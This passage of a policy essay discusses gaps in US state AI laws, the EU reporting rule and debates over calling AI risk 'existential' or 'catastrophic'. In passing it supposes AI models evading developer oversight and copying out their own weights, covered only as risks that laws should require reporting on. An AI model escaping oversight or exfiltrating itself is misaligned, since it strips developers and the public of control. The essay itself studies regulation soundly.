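Other rules partly fill the gap. The developer has to assess the risk that a model it uses internally will evade the developer's oversight, and send the state summaries of those assessments. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if no one has been injured yet. But neither is a good substitute for an immediate report, because the summaries normally come only every three months and an employee has to be willing to come forward.

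The European Code handles this case better. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights, even if nobody has been hurt. The states could adopt a similar rule without much burden. It would help both people who fear a takeover that kills everyone and people who mainly want to stop a stolen model from being used for fraud.

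Harm that builds up gradually is harder to cover. The state laws count only deaths, injuries and damage from a single incident. If AI systems carried out 1,000 frauds costing $10 million each, the total loss would be $10 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. A slow loss of human influence over governments and companies might never involve an incident. The exception for lawful federal activity could also exclude a government's use of AI to make its rule permanent, if the government had first made its actions legal. The European definition is broad enough to include harm to fundamental rights and society, though a regulator would still have to show that a particular model posed the risk.

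States may have limited time to fix these gaps. California's yearly review of its law covers how the law defines the models and companies it regulates, but not how it defines catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in its annual reports, but these begin in 2028, and Congress may have acted by then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Her proposal could determine whether a state may require a report about an escaped model that has hurt nobody.

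### What people prefer to hear

Unlike legislators, who can define "catastrophic" in a statute, campaigners have to rely on what the word already means to their audience. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety named extinction directly in a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest of the sentence listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which most forecasters think people would probably survive. Readers could therefore agree that AI belonged on the list without deciding how much worse extinction would be.

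A year earlier, Alexander had argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* for talking about "existential risk" instead of longtermism, at least with people who aren't philosophers. He wrote that the phrase "existential risk" directs listeners' objections to the most important question, whether AI is likely to kill them soon. One reader agreed that anyone asked to work on AI risk has to be persuaded about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds a step.

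MacAskill replied with evidence from message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. As he described them, messages about longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular with educated members of the public. The three most popular messages said roughly the following:

- COVID-19 showed the need to prepare for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future.
- Any one threat may be unlikely in a given year, but the chance that your children or grandchildren will face one is uncomfortably high.
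- We should ensure a good future for our children's children, and for their children too.

None of them mentions extinction or AI. When the researchers compared names for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, well ahead of "existential risk". People also ranked AI last among about ten risks the government might prepare for, though MacAskill didn't think this showed very much.

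These results support using "global catastrophic risk" with a general audience, but they are weak evidence about AI campaigns. The researchers didn't test a message about AI risk, and they ran the tests before ChatGPT made the subject familiar. People may also like a phrase without changing how they vote or where they donate. MacAskill, who was promoting a book on longtermism at the time, stressed that the best wording depends heavily on the audience. He noted that "future generations" and "the unborn" can get very different reactions, even though they may refer to the same people.

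The popularity of the messages about grandchildren also doesn't show that the public shares longtermist values. Someone can care deeply about three generations of her own family but give little weight to people born a million years from now. Her loss ratio k would be higher than if she counted only living people, but far below the millions.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

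After the 2023 statement, critics argued that warnings about extinction were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, worried that the warnings would also divert money and lawmakers' time. The concern is reasonable because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. But worry about extinction could also make people pay more attention to AI's other effects.

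*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then said how worried they were about different dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

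That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or fraud. It is less informative about institutions, because a committee can't hold two hearings at once as easily as a person can worry about two things. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from following years of news coverage.

The evidence from institutions is mixed, but there is little sign that warnings about extinction have drawn much attention or money away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, since revoked, covered discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly four times as much per year. One grant can't show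 what would have happened without the warnings, and foundations often plan their grants long in advance.

Colorado later weakened its protections against present harms. According to Broadband Breakfast, in May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC complained that this removed many safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the earlier law. Opposition to regulation seems much more likely to explain the change than too much concern about extinction.

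### The case for the milder term, and against it

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety called Coefficient Giving since 2025, renamed a group of its grants from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". The newer label fits work, such as detecting pandemics, that people can support for different reasons.

The milder term, "catastrophic", also lets people cooperate without settling whether AI could kill everyone. A legislator who finds that idea absurd may still vote for security rules that would stop terrorists from stealing a model. Many arguments about extinction concern details that don't affect whether the rules are worth having, such as whether a few thousand people on remote islands would survive, so avoiding the word "extinction" may get the same rules passed with much less argument.

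One disadvantage of the word "catastrophic" is that people use it for anything from a bank's $500 million loss to the deaths of billions. Adding "global" excludes the bank's loss but still leaves a wide range. If a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 2% chance of causing a survivable disaster, she can truthfully say the chance of a catastrophe is 12%. A listener who imagines a long power cut won't realize that most of that 12% is the risk of everyone dying.

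The term "existential risk" can mislead too. Suppose another researcher puts the chance of a survivable disaster at 10% and the chance of extinction at 0.1%. If he talks only about "existential risk", his audience may think he expects humanity to die out, even though survivable disasters make up about 99% of the total probability he assigns to disaster. People also often take "existential" to mean "extinction", which can lead them to overlook other existential risks, such as permanent dictatorship and loss of control.

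If campaigners mainly fear extinction but talk in public only about smaller disasters, legislators can't properly judge their proposals. The campaigners may also lose support once the smaller problem seems under control. A government that had secured its DNA suppliers and power grids might reasonably think it had done what the campaigners asked, and be surprised that they still wanted to stop the most advanced AI development. Opponents could then accuse them, with some justification, of having hidden their real aim.

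Campaigners can avoid much of this by describing the event they fear and roughly how likely they think it is, instead of relying on a label. This takes longer, and some audiences will find it less appealing. Campaigners who fear extinction can consistently support a law with a threshold as low as 51 deaths, as long as they don't tell legislators that preventing 51 deaths is their main reason.
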